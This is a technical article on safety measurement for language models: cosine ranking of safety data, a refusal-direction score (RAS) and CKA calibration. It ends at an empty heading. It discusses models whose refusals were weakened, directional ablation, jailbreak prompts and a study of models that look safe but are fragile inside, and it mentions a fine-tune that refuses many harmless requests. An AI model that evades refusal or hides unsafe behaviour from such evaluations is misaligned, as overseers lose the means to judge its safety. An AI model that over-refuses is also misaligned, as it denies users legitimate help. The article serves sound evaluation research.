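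A shared vector can raise cosines by different amounts and so change the ranking. Suppose the downstream direction is $(1, 0)$ and two safety examples have the activations $A = (5, 1)$ and $B = (1, 1)$. Their cosines with the downstream direction are 0.98 and 0.71, so $A$ ranks first. After adding $(10, 10)$ to all three vectors, the cosines are 0.994 for $A$ and 0.999 for $B$, so $B$ ranks first.

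The reason is that a large shared vector $c$ turns cosine into a measure of distance. For two activations $c + a$ and $c + b$, when $a$ and $b$ are small compared with $c$,

$$\cos(c + a,\ c + b) \approx 1 - \frac{\lVert a_\perp - b_\perp\rVert^2}{2\lVert c\rVert^2}$$

where $a_\perp$ and $b_\perp$ are the parts of $a$ and $b$ at right angles to $c$. An example that is unusual in any respect has a long $a_\perp$, so it is far from most other texts and gets a low score whatever the downstream dataset is. A typical example gets a high score.

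If the encoder's activations share a large vector, the low-similarity subsets would contain the most unusual safety examples and the high-similarity subsets the most typical. A more varied set of safety examples might well teach refusal better, which would explain why the low-similarity models were often safer before fine-tuning. This conjecture is easy to test. If it is right, the rankings for SAMSum and Alpaca should be nearly the same, because similarity to the downstream data would hardly affect them.

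Safety examples are also especially likely to be similar. Of the three that Hsiung and colleagues print, two begin with the same twenty or so words, in which the model declines the request and explains that it is just an AI. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* shows that activations can have far more in common than this, even for random word pairs, but its cosines came from averages over all tokens and do not show how large the shared part is at the last token of an answer.

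### What centering fixes

The usual remedy is to center the vectors before computing cosines, by subtracting their average as CKA does. In the first example, subtracting $(10, 10)$ brings the cosine back to 0. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, for instance, uses centered cosines.

Centering two datasets requires choosing which average to subtract. Subtracting each dataset's own average makes the comparison uninformative. The downstream activations then add up to zero, so the average dot product of any safety example with them is exactly zero, and the average cosine depends only on how the activations vary in length. Subtracting the average of all the examples is better, but the larger dataset dominates that average. With 52,000 Alpaca examples and 7,774 safety examples, the pooled average lies 87% of the way from the safety average to the Alpaca average. The Alpaca average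 is therefore small after centering, and small errors can change its direction.

Giving both datasets equal weight avoids this problem. The subtracted average is then the midpoint between the two dataset averages, so the centered downstream average points along the mean-difference direction from the safety data to the downstream data. This makes it clearer what the ranking measures, but the direction still reflects every average difference between the datasets, including differences in length and format.

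Centering also doesn't stop an entry that is large and varies from text to text from dominating the cosine. Take four activations whose average is already zero: $(40, 1)$, $(40, -1)$, $(-40, 1)$ and $(-40, -1)$. Suppose the first entry depends on whether the answer is a list and the second on whether it is harmful. Then a harmful list and a harmless list have a cosine of 0.999, while a harmful list and a harmful answer that isn't a list have a cosine of −0.999.

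Standardizing, which divides each entry by its standard deviation, gives both entries the same influence. In the example, the four activations become $(1, 1)$, $(1, -1)$, $(-1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, and both of those cosines become 0. But standardizing also enlarges entries that contain only noise, and the result depends on the sample of texts used to estimate the standard deviations.

There may be no correct scale to recover. Suppose a researcher reads the final hidden state after the last normalization layer. Multiplying its first entry by 10 and dividing the matching output weights by 10 would not change the model's predictions. For example, with output weights $(2, 3)$, the activation $(1, 1)$ gives a score of 5, and so does the rescaled activation $(10, 1)$ with weights $(0.2, 3)$. But the cosine between $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ is 0, while the cosine between $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$ is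 0.98. Since both versions of the model make the same predictions, its behaviour gives no reason to prefer one cosine over the other, and the choice of scale needs a separate justification.

Adding a second set of anchors can also remove what texts have in common. He et al. tried this in the version of their method that compares gradients, the changes to the weights that training on an example would cause. With harmful anchors alone, the ranking failed on Alpaca, where the 100 highest-scoring examples led to an ASR of 46.6% and the 100 lowest-scoring to 53.1%. When they also subtracted each example's similarity to safe answers to the same harmful requests, the ASRs were 66.5% and 3.8%. For an example $g$, an average harmful anchor $a$ and an average safe anchor $b$, the new score is $g \cdot a - g \cdot b = g \cdot (a - b)$, so anything the two anchors share cancels out.

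*Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) scores fine-tuning examples against the average activations of both safe and unsafe references, which He and colleagues did not do with activations. It takes these activations from the layer where scaling the weights changes the model's refusal rate most, so the choice of layer is at least linked to the model's behaviour.

### Measuring how much the encoder matters

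Some research on selecting data for general ability compares encoders. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) selected 10,000 training examples with each of three representations and measured how much the selections overlapped. The two selections based on model embeddings overlapped more with each other than with the one from LESS, which uses gradients and favoured shorter texts. *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making* (2025) trained models on data selected with different encoders and compared their average scores on three ability benchmarks. The scores were 63.56% and 63.71% with two encoders built for text search, and 62.89% with a weighted average of a language model's hidden states. Using the last token's hidden state instead gave 63.89%, so changing the token rule made about as much difference as changing the encoder. These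 results do not measure safety, and similar benchmark scores do not mean that the encoders chose the same examples.

An experiment could start with the 7,774 safety examples and one downstream dataset, and rank the examples with several encoders. These should include the UltraChat model without safety data, Llama-2-7B-Chat, and a Gemma model with the same UltraChat training. This stage takes little compute because the encoders only have to process the texts. The encoders do not need to share a coordinate system, because the researcher compares only their rankings.

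The overlap between two encoders' top subsets needs a baseline. Two unrelated rankings would share about $1000^2/7774 \approx 129$ of their top 1,000 examples. They would share about 3,216 of their top 5,000, or 64%, so even a high overlap could be due to chance. Training a second copy of the UltraChat encoder with a different random seed would show how much two rankings differ when the training recipe stays the same. A ranking by answer length alone would be a useful control. If it overlaps with the encoders' rankings as much as they do with each other, the activations may add very little beyond length. The researcher should repeat these comparisons with raw, centered and standardized cosines.

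Two different subsets might produce equally safe models, so even a low overlap would not prove that the choice of encoder changes the conclusion. The second stage should therefore use examples that two encoders rank differently. One group of target models would learn safety from examples that the first encoder ranks high and the second ranks low, and another group from the reverse. Both groups would then undergo the same downstream fine-tuning, with harmfulness measured before and after. If similarity weakens safety and only the first encoder measures it properly, the first group should lose more safety than the second. If both groups lose the same amount, the disagreement between the encoders has no visible effect on safety.

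This stage requires many training runs. If scores vary between runs as much as they did when He et al. trained on all of Alpaca, a 10-point difference would need about seven runs per group to reach twice its standard error, and a 5-point difference would need about 27.

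## Scoring a model with a refusal direction taken from another

A refusal direction taken from another model affects a safety result directly, because the target model's score is its alignment with that direction, whereas an encoder affects the result indirectly through the training data it selects. A detailed example is the Refusal Alignment Score (RAS), which Huang and colleagues published in June 2026 and have since revised. RAS rates a model from 0 to 100 without having it generate any text. Its intended uses include auditing models with public weights and checking whether a new fine-tune has become less likely to refuse.

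### From a borrowed direction to a raw score

Huang and colleagues set up the score separately for the Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B families, using each family's official instruct model as the reference. Raw directions do not transfer between families, and *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of only 0.01 between the refusal directions of two different architectures.

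The method first runs 11 safe and 11 unsafe requests through the reference model and records the activation at the last input token after each layer. The refusal direction $\hat r_\ell$ for layer $\ell$ is the difference between the two sets' mean activations at that layer, scaled to length 1.

A person then picks a window $W$ of consecutive layers by inspecting plots. In a good window, the reference model's safe and unsafe requests are separated along the direction by a large gap that is stable from layer to layer. The scores should also put the calibration models, a group of relatives whose ASR is already known, in roughly the order of their ASR. The windows are layers 22–30 for Llama, 27–29 for Gemma and 22–26 for Qwen. Because the choice of window depends partly on the known ASRs, a good ordering of the calibration models is weak evidence for the method.

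Next, the target model $M$ processes the 11 unsafe requests $U$. Its unsafe score is the average cosine between its activations and the reference's directions:

$$\text{Unsafe}(M) = \frac{1}{|W|\,|U|}\sum_{\ell \in W}\sum_{u \in U}\cos\big(h^M_\ell(u),\ \hat r_\ell\big)$$

The jailbreak score is the same average over 11 jailbreak prompts, which wrap the unsafe requests in adversarial framing. The raw score $s(M)$ is the mean of the unsafe and jailbreak scores. Llama's reference has an unsafe score of 0.283 and a jailbreak score of 0.193, so its raw score is 0.238.

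The target model never processes the safe requests, so a model whose activations pointed along the refusal direction for every prompt would get a high score, even if it refused safe requests too.

### Calibration and the 0–100 scale

Raw scores are not comparable across model families. Gemma's reference model has a raw score of only 0.009, although it refuses most harmful requests. Huang and colleagues rescale the scores using seven calibration models for Llama and five each for Gemma and Qwen. Some of these are ordinary fine-tunes, and others have had their refusals weakened. The ASR figures come from a judge model's assessment of responses to the HEx-PHI requests.

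The rescaling starts from the drop $d(M) = s_{\text{ref}} - s(M)$, which is how far a model's score falls below its reference's. The anchor $b$ is the median drop among calibration models with an ASR of at least 80%. Llama has three such models, with drops of 0.235, 0.378 and 0.406, so its anchor is 0.378. A model whose drop equals the anchor scores as far below the reference as a typical unsafe model in its family.

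A multiplier $\gamma$ then corrects for how much behaviour worsens as the raw score falls. For each calibration model with a lower raw score and a higher ASR than the reference, one divides the rise in ASR by $d/b$. The median of these ratios is the family's slope: 0.585 for Llama, 0.622 for Qwen and 0.956 for Gemma. The multiplier compares the family's slope with the middle one of the three and keeps half of the difference, so Llama's is $1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.585/0.622 - 1) \approx 0.971$. An S-shaped curve turns the result into a score:

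$$\text{RAS}(M) = \frac{100}{1 + \exp\!\big(5\,(\gamma\, d(M)/b - 0.75)\big)}$$

| Family | Reference's raw score | Anchor $b$ | Multiplier $\gamma$ | Reference's ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.238 | 0.378 | 0.971 | 10.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.009 | 0.141 | 1.269 | 23.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.242 | 0.331 | 1.000 | 23.6% |

The multiplier makes one family's scores depend on how another family is calibrated. Huang and colleagues also tried calibrating Llama with weakened versions of its own reference, which raised Llama's slope from 0.585 to 0.733 and made it the middle value. This would lower Qwen's multiplier from 1 to 0.924. A Qwen model with a raw score of 0.0055 would then rise from 55 to 61 points, even though neither that model nor its reference had changed.

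### Working through checkpoint M-4

The weakened versions form a series of checkpoints that runs from the official Llama model, M0, to M-12. ASR rises at every step, from 10.6% to 90.3%. Checkpoint M-4 has an unsafe score of 0.051 and a jailbreak score of −0.047, which gives a raw score of 0.0020. Its drop is $0.2380 - 0.0020 = 0.2360$, and the rest follows from the formula:

$$\frac{0.9706 \times 0.2360}{0.378} \approx 0.606, \qquad \text{RAS} = \frac{100}{1 + e^{5(0.606 - 0.75)}} = \frac{100}{1 + e^{-0.72}} \approx 67$$

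M-4 complies with 44.8% of the harmful requests, so its behavioural score on the same scale, $100(1 - \text{ASR})$, is about 55. The formula's score is 8 to 15 points higher than the behavioural score at all 13 checkpoints. Reading 67 as the percentage of harmful requests that M-4 refuses would overestimate its safety, and Huang and colleagues warn against reading the score this way.

The score also depends on the constant 0.75, which sets the centre of the curve. Huang and colleagues tried values from 0.40 to 1.10. M-4 would score 26 at 0.40 and 92 at 1.10. Moving the centre changed the scores by up to 20 points on average, but the rank correlation with behaviour stayed at 0.851. A RAS of 67 is therefore mainly useful for comparison with other scores from the same setup.

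After setup, scoring took about 14 seconds per model, while generating and judging answers took 572 seconds for the Llama reference and 6,310 for the Gemma one. But calibrating Llama requires ASR figures for eight models, including the reference. If generating and judging answers took as long for each model as for the reference, RAS would save time overall only from the ninth target onwards.

### Agreement with behaviour on 18 held-out models

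Huang and colleagues tested the score on 18 models that they describe as held out from calibration, six from each family. The Pearson correlation between RAS and $100(1 - \text{ASR})$, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, was 0.934. The Spearman correlation, which compares only ranks, was 0.851. RAS and $100(1 - \text{ASR})$ put 127 of the 153 pairs of models (83.0%) in the same order.

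Pairs agreed more often within families (40 of 45) than across them (87 of 108). One would expect this if each family's direction is useful but calibration between families is only approximate.

Six models per family is a small sample. Llama and Qwen each had 14 of 15 pairs in the right order, and a random ranking would do that well less than 1% of the time. Gemma had 12 of 15, which a random ranking would match or beat about 7% of the time, and the confidence interval for its rank correlation includes zero. Gemma's Pearson correlation was still 0.994. A few models with very low scores and very high ASRs can make that correlation high even when models with similar scores are in the wrong order.

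The choice of targets also makes good agreement easier to reach. Judging by their names, eight of the 18 (two Llama models, three Gemma and three Qwen) have had their refusals weakened. If these have the highest ASRs in their families, a score that only separated weakened models from the others, and ordered the remaining pairs at random, would get about 35.5 of the 45 within-family pairs right. RAS got 40 right, so it seems to provide some information beyond this division, but much less than the overall correlation suggests.

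One Qwen target has the same model name as one of the calibration models, and the target list omits the target's publisher, so the two may be the same model. Also, half of each raw score comes from jailbreak prompts, but the HEx-PHI requests used to measure ASR are direct, so the validation doesn't test whether the jailbreak half predicts how a model responds to jailbreaks.

### Models that the reference misjudges

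Every reference model scores 97.70, because its drop is zero and $100/(1 + e^{-3.75}) \approx 97.70$. The behavioural figures of the three official models are lower, at 89.4, 77.0 and 76.4. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 would also score 97.70 if it were the reference for a Mistral family, although *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* measured its ASR on HarmBench at 52.1%.

The table applies the formula to M-4 and to models from the calibration sets, together with the references.

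| Model | Family | Raw score | RAS | $100(1 - \text{ASR})$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official reference | Gemma | 0.009 | 98 | 77 |
| document-writer | Gemma | −0.003 | 96 | 66 |
| opus-reasoning-distill | Gemma | −0.035 | 86 | 92 |
| M-4 | Llama | 0.002 | 67 | 55 |
| Lexi-Uncensored-V2 | Llama | 0.004 | 68 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Uncensored | Llama | −0.103 | 35 | 37 |
| Official reference | Qwen | 0.242 | 98 | 76 |
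| MAGIC | Qwen | 0.301 | 99 | 86 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-Uncensored | Qwen | 0.006 | 55 | 2 |

In the Gemma family, opus-reasoning-distill complies with 7.6% of harmful requests and the official model with 23.0%, yet the official model scores 12 points higher. The document-writing model also outscores opus-reasoning-distill, although it complies with harmful requests more than four times as often. Huang and colleagues suggest that some models become safer through mechanisms that a single reference direction does not capture. They kept the official model as the reference because it is the family's standard aligned release.

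The low RAS of opus-reasoning-distill might reflect an internal fragility that ASR misses, but nobody has shown this. *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues, 2026) built models that behave safely but are fragile inside. Such fragility cannot explain RAS errors in the other direction.

The score for Lexi-Uncensored-V2 errs in the other direction, making the model look safer than it is. Lexi complies with 93.9% of harmful requests, but its unsafe score is still positive, at 0.064. Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano, another Llama calibration model, has almost the same unsafe score (0.074) but an ASR of 28.1%. After calibration, Lexi has almost the same RAS as M-4, whose ASR is less than half of Lexi's. The Qwen model in the last row is a similar case.

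A possible explanation is that Lexi still represents harmful requests as harmful but no longer refuses them. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* finds separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. The official Llama model refuses most of the unsafe requests and presumably answers the safe ones, so the difference between its averages may contain both signals. A target model can then align with the direction through the harmfulness signal alone.

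Lexi and the Qwen model were used in setting the calibration constants, so the validation figures exclude them. Each family has only six targets, so including even one model like Lexi could have noticeably lowered the reported agreement.

### Moving the zero point and replacing the direction

The reference model provides both the refusal direction and the zero point from which the drop is measured. Changing only the zero point keeps the order of models within a family but can change which ones pass a threshold.

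For example, one could keep the official Llama direction but measure drops from Configurable-Llama, a calibration model with an ASR of 12.7% and a raw score of 0.1055. With the other constants unchanged, Configurable-Llama would rise from 89 to 98 points, Lexi from 68 to 92, and DarkIdol, a model with an ASR of 93.6%, from 25 to 65. The order would stay the same, but DarkIdol would now pass at a threshold of 60. Refitting the anchor and the multiplier would lower DarkIdol to 22 and Lexi to 84, again without changing the order.

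Replacing the direction can change the order. For a single layer, let $\bar u_A$ be the average of model $A$'s activations after scaling each to length 1, and define $\bar u_B$ in the same way for model $B$. The difference between their scores is

$$s(A) - s(B) = (\bar u_A - \bar u_B)\cdot \hat r$$

This formula depends on the direction but not on the zero point. Suppose $\bar u_A - \bar u_B = (0.1, -0.2)$. With the direction $(1, 0)$, model $A$ scores 0.1 higher than model $B$. With $(0.8, 0.6)$, the difference is $0.08 - 0.12 = -0.04$, so $B$ scores higher. Two fairly similar directions, here with a cosine of 0.8, can therefore rank the same models differently.

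Differences of this size occur between related models. Nguyen and colleagues found that the cosine between the refusal directions of their example-trained and pair-trained versions of Gemma-2-9B fell from 0.8 to 0.72 in the later layers.

Du and colleagues found that such differences can affect behaviour. Besides the base model's direction, they tested one from another descendant of Llama-3.1-8B, which was fine-tuned only on example answers and refused 99% of harmful requests. After they removed this direction from the instruct model's activations, the instruct model still refused 36% of requests, compared with 1% after they removed its own direction. The other model's direction therefore captured much, but not all, of the instruct model's refusal mechanism.

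Closeness to a parent's direction is also a poor guide to safety when the parent itself often complies. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* trained Mistral-7B on three ordinary tasks in several ways:

| Training of Mistral-7B | Cosine with original refusal direction | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks only | 0.737 | 69.6% |
| Tasks plus examples of refusals and harmless answers | 0.718 | 1.0% |
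| Tasks plus a penalty for departing from the original model's outputs | 0.976 | 46.7% |

The first two versions have almost the same cosine but behave in opposite ways, and the version closest to the original kept most of its unsafe behaviour. This is a reason for caution about RAS, but it doesn't test RAS directly, because these cosines compare two directions and RAS compares a target's activations with one direction.

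The version with a 1.0% ASR also refused 66.4% of a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, up from 13.0% for the original model. Refusing harmless requests would not worsen its RAS or its ASR.

The same study gives an example of refusal that does not depend on the measured direction. After training on the refusal examples, Llama-3-8B refused every harmful request in the test. Removing its own newly extracted direction eliminated only 6% of those refusals, compared with 69% in the original model. A score based on a single direction could easily underrate such a model.

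### What the robustness tests cover

Huang and colleagues tested how much the Llama reference's direction depends on the choice of prompts. They built four more sets, each with 11 safe, 11 unsafe and 11 jailbreak prompts, and extracted a direction from each. Over layers 22–30, the ten pairwise cosine similarities between the five directions averaged 0.939 and ranged from 0.888 to 0.974.

Two directions with a cosine of 0.939 are about 20 degrees apart. An activation at right angles to one could have a cosine anywhere from −0.34 to 0.34 with the other, a range wider than the whole spread of Llama scores. The observed effect on the reference model was much smaller than this worst case. Its raw score averaged 0.298 when the direction and the scoring prompts came from the same set and 0.287 when they came from different sets. This difference of 0.011 changes Llama's RAS by at most 4 points, but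 it could change Gemma's by 13 because Gemma's anchor is much smaller.

They also checked how much the score varies with the number of scoring prompts, by keeping the original direction and drawing random samples from pools of 200 prompts. With 11 prompts, the standard deviation was 0.018 for the unsafe score and 0.042 for the jailbreak score. The unsafe score averaged 0.370 on the full pool, compared with 0.283 on the original prompts, and the jailbreak score averaged 0.229, compared with 0.193. The gap in the unsafe score is almost five standard deviations, so the original unsafe requests are not a typical sample from the pool.

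This does no harm as long as every model in a family receives the same prompts. But if someone scored a new target on prompts from the pool and kept the old calibration, a target that responded as the reference does would get a raw score about 0.06 too high. That is a difference of up to 20 points in the middle of the scale.

All of these tests use the Llama reference. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts, refusal directions stayed stable in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, with cosines above 0.9. In the early and middle layers of their fine-tuned Qwen3-8B models, the cosines dropped to between 0.7 and 0.8, so stability in one model family does not guarantee stability in another.

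The layer plots had a similar shape for all five prompt sets, and layers 22–30 were in the stable region each time. This supports using those layers for the reference model, but the best layers for a target model may differ. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can move both the layer and the token position where the refusal direction is found. The parent model's direction may still be useful after such a move. In a medical version of Llama-2-7B-chat, adding the parent's direction at the layer where the fine-tuned model's own direction was found cut the success rate of GCG, an automated attack, from 31% to 4%.

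*Anchoring Refusal Direction* found that drift in the Llama models it studied tends to increase with depth. If this also holds for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the window of layers 22–30 covers much of the region where a target's own direction has moved furthest. A low RAS could then mean either that the target has moved away from refusal or that it still refuses along a rotated direction. *RefusalGuard* distinguishes these two kinds of drift.

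Huang and colleagues did not test whether the targets keep the same ranking when the prompts change, the window is selected again or another reference is used. The calibration sets already contain models that could serve as a second reference, with ASRs close to or below those of the official models: Configurable-Llama (12.7% against 10.6%), MAGIC for Qwen (13.9% against 23.6%) and opus-reasoning-distill for Gemma (7.6% against 23.0%).

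One could extract directions from these models, select new windows and rank the 18 targets again. At 14 seconds per model, scoring alone would take about four minutes. If the old and new rankings agree, the choice between these references matters little. If a target ranks near the top with one reference and near the bottom with the other, its position depends on which model's refusals it resembles. One would then have to test the target's behaviour to find out which ranking is more accurate.

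## Comparing whole sets of activations with CKA

Projecting onto a refusal direction reduces each activation to a single number. CKA uses every entry of the activations and doesn't require the two models to share a coordinate system, so researchers use it to compare unrelated models and to measure how much fine-tuning has changed a model overall. But CKA discards information that many safety claims depend on, and its scores mean little without a baseline score from two unrelated models.

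### Changes that CKA cannot detect

CKA does not change under reflection, just as it does not change under rotation or uniform scaling. Suppose one model gives every harmful request the activation 1 and every harmless request −1, while another model does the reverse. The CKA between them is 1, because both models group the same requests together.

Centering also hides the effect of adding the same vector to every activation, because the average moves by that vector and is then subtracted. Arditi and colleagues showed that adding a refusal direction to a model's activations can make it refuse harmless requests. If this addition is the same for every activation in a layer, CKA with the original is still exactly 1 at that layer, even if the model now refuses everything. CKA can fall in later layers, which may respond differently to different prompts.

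Centering removes any shift shared by all the prompts, so the choice of prompts affects which changes CKA can detect. If fine-tuning shifts the activations for all harmful requests by the same amount in the same direction, CKA on harmful requests alone does not change. On a mix of harmful and harmless requests, the same shift changes the distances between the two groups, so CKA can fall. But the lower score is not enough to tell which feature changed or whether the model became safer.

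### What unrelated models score

CKA can be near 1 even for unrelated activations when the vectors are wide and the inputs are few. For example, suppose two models' activations are independent of each other and isotropic, meaning that they vary equally in all $d$ directions, with a variance of 1 in each. In each of the two $n$-by-$n$ similarity tables that CKA compares, the diagonal entries are the inputs' similarities to themselves, which are all about $d$. The other entries average 0 and have a variance of $d$.

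To get the cosine between the tables, we multiply them entry by entry and add up the products. The diagonals contribute about $nd^2$, and the other products roughly cancel out. The squared length of each table is about $nd^2 + n^2d$, so

$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{nd^2}{nd^2 + n^2d} = \frac{d}{d+n}$$

For 300 prompts and vectors with 4,096 entries, the CKA score expected by chance is 0.93. Every input resembles itself in any model, and with so few inputs this trivial agreement makes up almost the whole score. Reducing the chance score to 0.1 would take about 37,000 prompts.

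Real activations usually give a lower chance score, because a few directions carry most of their variation. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the general formula. Averaged over all random pairings of the inputs, CKA is

$$\frac{\sqrt{D_A D_B}}{n-1}, \qquad D = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances of a model's activations along their principal directions. $D$ is the effective dimension. If $k$ directions have equal variance and the others have none, $D$ equals $k$. If one direction has a variance of 100 and a hundred others have a variance of 1, $D$ is $200^2/10{,}100 \approx 4$. Two models with an effective dimension of 4 have a chance score of about 0.01 on 300 prompts. With an effective dimension of 100, it is 0.33. The chance score therefore has to come from the activations themselves, since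 the width of the vectors is not enough to determine it.

A high chance score also hides real differences. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proved that with a fixed number of inputs, wider vectors can push CKA towards 1 even when two models share only part of their signal. The calculation above shows how strong the effect is. If $s$ is the CKA that isotropic models would have with unlimited inputs, and $b = d/(d+n)$ is the chance score, then

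$$\text{CKA} \approx b + (1-b)\,s$$

With activation vectors of 4,096 entries and 300 prompts, two models with a true similarity of 0.25 get a CKA score of 0.95. Unrelated models score 0.93, and identical ones score 1.

### Shuffling the inputs and debiasing the score

Gröger and colleagues estimate the chance score by shuffling. They keep the first model's activations in order and shuffle the rows of the second model's table, so that CKA compares each prompt with a randomly chosen one. They repeat this at least 200 times, and set a threshold $\tau$ at the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores together with the observed score $s_{\text{obs}}$. The calibrated score is

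$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{s_{\text{obs}} - \tau}{1 - \tau}\right)$$

Calibration changes an observed CKA of 0.80 to 0.33 if the threshold is 0.70, and to 0.78 if the threshold is 0.10. On independent random data, raw CKA rose with the width of the vectors, while the calibrated score stayed at zero. For linear CKA, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on an old graphics card, so running time is no reason to omit them.

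Debiased CKA instead corrects the score with a formula that leaves out the diagonals of the two tables, which cause most of the inflation, and adjusts for their removal. Shi and colleagues show that the debiased score averages exactly 0 over random pairings, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/(n(n-3))}$, or about 0.005 for 300 prompts. In the simulations by Gröger and colleagues, it agreed closely with calibration by shuffling.

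Shuffling assumes that the inputs are interchangeable, but safety studies often mix harmful and harmless prompts. Two models can have nothing in common except that each gives all harmful prompts one activation and all harmless prompts another, and their CKA will still be 1. A free shuffle mixes the two groups and gives a chance score near 0, so the similarity looks far above chance. Shuffling only within each group leaves the score at 1, which shows that the models share nothing beyond the grouping. Gröger and colleagues recommend such restricted shuffles for grouped data. A claim that two models represent harmful requests alike in detail needs a restricted shuffle, though a free one is enough to show that they are similar in some way.

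### Searching for the best-matching layers

Many studies compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two models with 32 layers each give 1,024 pairs. If unrelated layers scored 0.30 on average with a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest of four independent scores would be about 0.32, and the highest of 1,024 about 0.365. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real effect is smaller, but deeper models still have an advantage. Gröger and colleagues correct for this advantage by repeating the whole search after each shuffle, using the same shuffle for all layers. They then compare the observed maximum with the shuffled maxima.

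They applied this calibration to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models of different kinds become more alike as they become more capable. They compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images. Calibration reduced the correlation between a language model's capability and its highest CKA with a vision model from 0.86 to 0.45. They also measured neighbour overlap, the share of each input's ten nearest neighbours that two models have in common. Its correlation with capability hardly changed, from 0.85 to 0.84. Calibration therefore weakened the evidence that CKA grows with capability, but all 204 pairs were still more similar than expected by chance.

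Shi and colleagues replied in October 2026 that the correction itself can remove such a trend. The pair of layers with the highest chance score tends to set the threshold for a maximum, even if another pair has the highest observed score. Suppose a small language model's best score is 0.60 and its highest chance score is 0.20, while a large model's are 0.70 and 0.50. The calibrated scores are 0.50 and 0.40, so the small model ranks first. But if the chance score at the best-matching layers is 0.10 for both models, calibrating at those layers gives 0.56 and 0.67, and the large model ranks first.

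They tested this on four families of language models. The table shows the rank correlation between model size and highest CKA, averaged over 17 vision models.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the model, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. The LLaMA-1 reversal rests on only three model sizes, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. They had predicted that the LLaMA-1 trend would keep its sign if they calibrated each pair of layers before taking the maximum, but it fell to −0.88, so changing the order of the two steps does not make the search over layers reliable.

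The two papers also disagree about debiased CKA. In the first study, calibration reduced debiased CKA's correlation with capability from 0.65 to −0.01, but in the second it changed the trends by at most 0.06. The first result is hard to explain because, with 1,024 inputs, the standard deviation of debiased CKA under shuffling is only 0.0014, so calibration should subtract little. The studies group their models differently, which may account for some of the difference.

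The reply casts doubt on using calibrated maxima to rank models, but shuffling is still a valid test of whether two models are more similar than expected by chance, including after a search over layers. For a safety comparison, it is better to fix the layer in advance and report the score beside its own chance score.

### Outliers, moved points and other measures

Even at a fixed layer, the trends depended on how Shi and colleagues prepared the activations. Their main procedure clips extreme values and then scales each activation to length 1. With this procedure, the BLOOMZ trends at the middle layer were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. With scaling alone, they were −1.00 and −0.92, which reversed the conclusion.

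*Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) explains why CKA is so sensitive to such values. When each activation is a single number, linear CKA is the squared correlation between the two models' activations. For example, if four prompts have the activations 1, −1, 1, −1 in one model and 1, 1, −1, −1 in another, CKA is 0. Adding a fifth prompt with the activation 20 in both models raises CKA to 0.98, so one very unusual prompt can make two models look almost identical even when their activations on the other prompts are uncorrelated.

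An outlier in only one of the two sets has the opposite effect. Suppose four prompts have the activations $(1, 0)$, $(-1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$. If fine-tuning moves the third to $(0, 21)$ and leaves the others unchanged, the CKA between the old and new activations is 0.50. A probe that separates the third prompt from the fourth by the sign of the second entry works as before. Davari and colleagues prove that moving a whole subset of points can also lower CKA while the classes remain linearly separable. They also altered networks so that the CKA scores changed considerably but the networks' behaviour did not.

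Switching to another measure does not remove the problem. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) compared more than twenty similarity measures in the *ReSi* benchmark, using tests with known correct answers, such as grouping networks by how many of their training labels were random. No measure did best across all tests and types of network.

Neighbour overlap has a low chance score, about 0.03 for ten neighbours among 300 prompts. This score depends on the number of inputs but not on the width of the vectors. Shi and colleagues found that the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384, but was much more stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of images. Debiased CKA and neighbour overlap have different weaknesses, so using them together gives some protection.

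### Settings in three recent studies

Three studies from 2026 illustrate these properties. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues use CKA to locate the layers where fine-tuning harms safety. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang measure how much a system prompt (the instructions that come before a conversation) changes a model's activations. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, they compare different models on reasoning problems. The last column of the table gives $d/(d+n)$ for each study's settings.

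| Study | Reference | Layers | Tokens | Inputs per score | Chance score if isotropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Same model before fine-tuning | Every layer | Last token | 300 prompts | 0.87 (3B model), 0.92 (7B model) |
| Usama and Chang, system prompts | Same model without a system prompt | Every layer | Tokens of one query | Number of tokens not reported | 0.995 for 20 tokens and 4,096 entries |
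| Usama and Chang, reasoning | None; 14 models compared in pairs | Several depths | Last token | 201 hard or 224 easy problems | 0.95 for 4,096 entries |

### Drift on harmful and harmless prompts

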